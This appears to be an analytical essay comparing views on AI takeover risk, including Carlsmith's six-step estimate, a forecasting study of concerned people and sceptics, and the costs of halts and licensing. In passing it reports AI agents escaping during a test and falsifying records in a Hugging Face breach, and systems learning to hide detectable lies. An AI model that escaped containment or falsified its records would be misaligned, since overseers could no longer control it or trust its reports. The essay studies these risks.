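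Sanders wants to combine a national moratorium on data centres with a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. This might get people who are angry about their electricity bills to support measures against the danger from advanced AI, which they seldom think about. It could also lose the votes of Republican senators who fear that danger but want the data centres built.

Other interests are already competing to direct public pressure over AI. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' oversight plans cover safety incidents at AI companies, but also surveillance tools and a spying scandal at Nvidia that strengthened the push to limit chip sales. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

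## How do assessors weigh the two sides, and why do they disagree?

Jonah Sinick expected leaders to handle AI about as well as anyone could. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die unless governments stop the most advanced AI altogether. They differ partly in how much they trust institutions, but much of their disagreement is about how hard it is to make a powerful AI system safe and how long people have to do it.

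### The main positions

Yudkowsky has long distrusted ordinary politics. *Elites and AI* quotes his 2009 reply to the question of what competitive or political system would make squabbling AIs safer than one well-designed AI. He answered "None" and compared the question to asking how to move your legs to walk faster than a jet plane.

Yudkowsky's later position rests mainly on a technical premise, which is also the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a careful company that builds superintelligence is no safer than a careless one. Audits and incident reports can at best show that a project is dangerous, and somebody still has to stop it. Since Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to misread the warnings, they think only an international halt would be adequate. Such pessimism was common at MIRI. Anna Salamon, who thought people had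 a strong incentive to solve the problem together, said many of her colleagues would call a 40% chance of human survival absurdly optimistic.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also wants a ban now, without waiting for another warning shot. Luke Muehlhauser's verdict, "probably not", was weaker. He doubted every step of the argument for hope but called for more investigation rather than a halt.

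Sinick gave several reasons for optimism in *Elites and AI*. People had used only two nuclear weapons in war, despite owning more than 10,000. Even leaders who care nothing for the far future have a reason to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. He thought that powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that this was becoming more true. He also expected people to check for dangers more thoroughly than the Manhattan Project had checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Readers replied that the physicists had settled that question with calculations before the first test, though the formal report came a year later.

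Sinick was right that more people would check. AISI exists, and outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. But OpenAI had about eight weeks of warnings before it contained its agents, so more checking helps only if somebody understands what the checkers find. His point about rational leaders looks weaker, because someone can be very good at winning power without being good at judging evidence about AI. President Trump called the danger a hoax.

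Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, took a middle position in *Success without Dignity* (2023). The title answers a post in which Yudkowsky proposed that humanity, with little hope of survival, should at least die with dignity. Karnofsky thought people had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He argued that the first dangerous systems might be only about as capable as people, and that fairly basic precautions might control them. Developers could then use those systems for safety research and for defence against other AI. He didn't see this as a reason to relax, because he thought the outcome was uncertain enough for each modest improvement to help.

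His hope depends on whether people can trust safety research done by AI. The Hugging Face breach is mixed evidence, because some agents falsified records but did so clumsily.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because organisations need time to learn what they can safely let it do. They think regulators and security teams can adapt by familiar means in the meantime. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand accidents and attacks.

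The breach of Hugging Face is a problem for this view. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't protect against agents that escape during a test, and AI companies adopt their own models for research very quickly. But security staff dealt with the breach in ordinary ways, which gives the view some support.

### What the argument for hope adds up to

Numbers help to show what a verdict like Muehlhauser's implies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that clear signals come before dangerous AI, a 70% chance that leaders then take safety measures, and a 60% chance that those measures are enough. These figures are invented, and Muehlhauser would find the first slightly generous. The chance that all three steps hold is

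0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38

So a person can find every step more likely than not and still expect the argument as a whole to fail.

But 38% isn't the chance that humanity survives. Leaders could ignore the problem and be lucky, because AI turned out to be easier to control than people feared. If the danger fails to materialise in half of the remaining 62% of cases, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

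0.38 + (0.5 × 0.62) ≈ 0.69

The next table varies that assumption, and also shows what happens if leaders become more likely to act.

| Share of the remaining cases in which the danger never materialises | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same, if leaders act 90% of the time instead of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 54% |
| 50% | 69% | 74% |
| 90% | 94% | 95% |

Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky would start from the top row or above it, where better leadership matters a great deal, while someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would start near the bottom, where it hardly matters. They could disagree about whether there is an emergency even if they agreed completely about how politicians behave.

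### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, made a more careful estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in April 2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

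| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Society fails to correct this, and nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
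| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these together gives about 5%. If we halve the fifth step to 20%, because we expect society to correct its mistakes more reliably, the product falls to 2.6%. If we double it to 80%, the product rises to 10.3%.

Carlsmith expected serious failures to provoke a response. Companies might recall products and governments might pass laws, and a frightening enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that had previously seemed impossible. He noted that drug companies also compete to be first but don't abandon safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market stop them. But he gave several ways correction could fail. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. He also thought the situation would already look dire by the time AI had done $1 trillion of damage,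 about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas.

The quality of the response also affects the fourth step, because he expected a good number of warning shots before any failure that large, so the damage would mean that people had not responded to them adequately. Halving the probabilities of the fourth and fifth steps lowers the total to 1.3%, while raising them to 95% and 80% increases it to 15%. A change in how well society responds can therefore change the total more than tenfold.

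Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. The result was about 1% with his lowest plausible figures and about 40% with his highest, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also said that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. He could have nearly reached that total without becoming less confident in institutions, because treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%.

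### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a long discussion would bring concerned people and sceptics closer, as it ought to if they simply misunderstood each other. In April and May 2023, they recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

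Two groups, one concerned about AI and one sceptical, forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap.

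The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* names four important disagreements between the groups: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how adequately society would respond. The study doesn't measure how much of the gap between the groups comes from their disagreement about society's response.

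The final medians of the sceptics and the concerned participants differ by a factor of about 170. As a rough estimate, if the four disagreements multiplied together and mattered equally, each would account for a factor of about 3.6. The disagreement about the human response would then be important, but resolving it would come nowhere near closing the gap between the two groups.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown seemed more likely than before. Even that lower forecast is 250 times the sceptics' median.

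Rosenberg and colleagues also recorded how participants would change their forecasts if certain events happened by 2030. Not everyone answered every question.

| Event | Concerned: more worried / less worried / no change | Sceptics: more worried / less worried / no change |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 0 / 11 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 5 |
| A six-month pause | 0 / 7 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 5 |
| Escalating warning shots | 3 / 4 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
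| METR or a similar group finds dangerous capabilities | 8 / 3 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 2 |

Regulation would reassure every concerned participant but only about half of the sceptics, perhaps because many sceptics already expected it. A warning shot would make most sceptics more worried, but four of the seven concerned people who answered would become less worried. Both reactions could be reasonable if those four expected the danger anyway and welcomed the chance to notice it early, as they may have. The question about dangerous capabilities was one of the best that participants came up with for bringing the groups together, but answering it would be expected to narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

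One sceptic compared society to an immune system because he expected people to respond to harm. An AI doing something bad would therefore not be enough to raise his forecast. In what he called a "warning paradox", his forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers were so worried that he expected them to work hard on the problem. He admitted that it was perhaps unwise to be more confident of their success than they were. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do the work on which the low forecast depends. Concerned participants answered that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems and that global efforts against nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short.

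A concerned participant lowered a forecast from 21% to 18% because it seemed somewhat likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. The EU now has such rules, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. Later expectations for the United States are more guarded, and Rob Wiblin guesses that a binding federal law will pass only after another shock. Such expectations are harder to score than the study's questions, most of which will resolve in 2030.

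The two groups disagreed less about what to do than their forecasts suggest. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so they should lead to the same policies.

A rough calculation suggests that a person can be very sceptical about extinction and still find the government's effort too small. The sceptics' 0.12% risk of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.03% every two decades. At that risk, Charles Jones's first, cautious formula implies that the United States should spend about 0.06% of GDP on safety, or some $17 billion a year. That is about 1,700 times the budget of the federal centre that tests frontier models, although companies and charities pay for other safety work. The result depends heavily on Jones's guess about how well such spending works.

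### When a strong response does harm

Spending more on safety research is a fairly mild response, but drastic measures could do damage of their own. Carlsmith cites the retreat from nuclear power after well-known accidents as evidence that countries can give up a tempting technology, though he also thinks this retreat may have done more harm than good. A frightened public could likewise make governments give up safe and valuable uses of AI.

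A more serious fear is that strong measures would put too much power in too few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to policies that try to limit the spread of advanced AI. If only a few licensed companies may build it, everyone depends on those companies, and a flaw in one model can affect millions of users at once. An authority enforcing a worldwide halt would have to monitor every large datacentre and be able to shut any of them down. Whoever controlled the authority could use those powers for other purposes.

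A government might also take over its country's AI companies and run a single national project. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, but more enmity between teams increases it. A rival country would have good reason to see a national project as a weapons programme, so taking over the companies to end their competition could start a worse race between states.

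How much this matters depends on the risk the measure removes. Suppose a worldwide halt would prevent every AI catastrophe but add a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 20%, which makes the halt worthwhile unless tyranny is more than 20 times as bad as the catastrophe. The sceptics' median is 0.12%, which makes it worthwhile only if the catastrophe is more than eight times as bad as tyranny. The two groups can therefore disagree strongly about a policy even if they share the same values.

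A country can also give up a technology without a world authority forcing it to. In *Elites and AI*, Bill Joy's main reason for hope is that the United States abandoned biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. It had realised that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so terrorists could get them. Developers could apply the same reasoning to an AI model that might be stolen. The precedent is less encouraging about rivals, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then broke it by running a large secret programme.

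The objection about concentrated power is strongest against a state-run project or a strict licensing system. It is weak against compulsory incident reports, independent audits and whistleblower protection, because these spread knowledge that a few companies now keep to themselves. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, since the company or country that won an unregulated race might hold more power than any regulator.

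### Institutions, technical difficulty and speed

Carlsmith's figures can help separate distrust of institutions from pessimism about the technology. His first three steps are mostly about AI itself, and the next two are largely about how people respond. The division is imperfect because regulation can make an unsafe system less attractive to use, and a more capable system is harder to correct. The table keeps his 95% for the last step.

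| | Carlsmith's figures for the response | The response is certain to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures for the technology | 5% | 20% |
| Dangerous AI is certain to be feasible, in demand and hard to make safe | 25% | 95% |

Someone who shares Carlsmith's view of the technology but has no faith in institutions would put the risk at only 20%. Someone who is completely pessimistic about the technology but not about institutions would put it at 25%. To be nearly certain of doom, a person has to be pessimistic about both, so evidence that Congress is slow, however good, can't by itself establish Yudkowsky's conclusion, and one good law wouldn't refute it.

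Assessors' views also depend on how fast they expect AI to progress. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to monitor, restrain and stop them. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than people's control over them, so the same institution can look competent to one observer and hopeless to another who expects faster progress. A widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous, because existing safeguards may still be more than adequate. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and warn that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement.

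In the adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group and the sceptics both put the chance of AI surpassing people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at around 90%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics expected institutions to have about four more centuries to respond, but did not necessarily trust them more.

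The table gives a rough summary of where the main assessors stand on each question.

| | Institutions | Making AI safe | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Fail by default | Beyond present methods | Nobody should count on having enough |
| Muehlhauser, 2013 | Often fail despite warnings | Leaders' measures would probably fall short | AI might arrive suddenly |
| Karnofsky | May be mediocre | Basic methods might control the first dangerous systems | Possibly short, but early systems can help |
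| Sinick, 2013 | Do about as well as people can | Left open | Enough for knowledge of the danger to spread |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adapt by familiar means | Ordinary safeguards go a long way | Decades |

These questions also affect one another. A fast race gives regulators less time, tempts companies to cut testing and leaves researchers with unfinished work. Sienicki and Sienicki examine several barriers that would have to fail before a catastrophe became permanent, including alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. If each of these six independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all six would fail is about 1.6%. Now suppose there is an even chance of a race, and each barrier fails 80% of the time in a race and 20% otherwise. Each still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all six fail rises to about 13%, roughly eight times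 as high.
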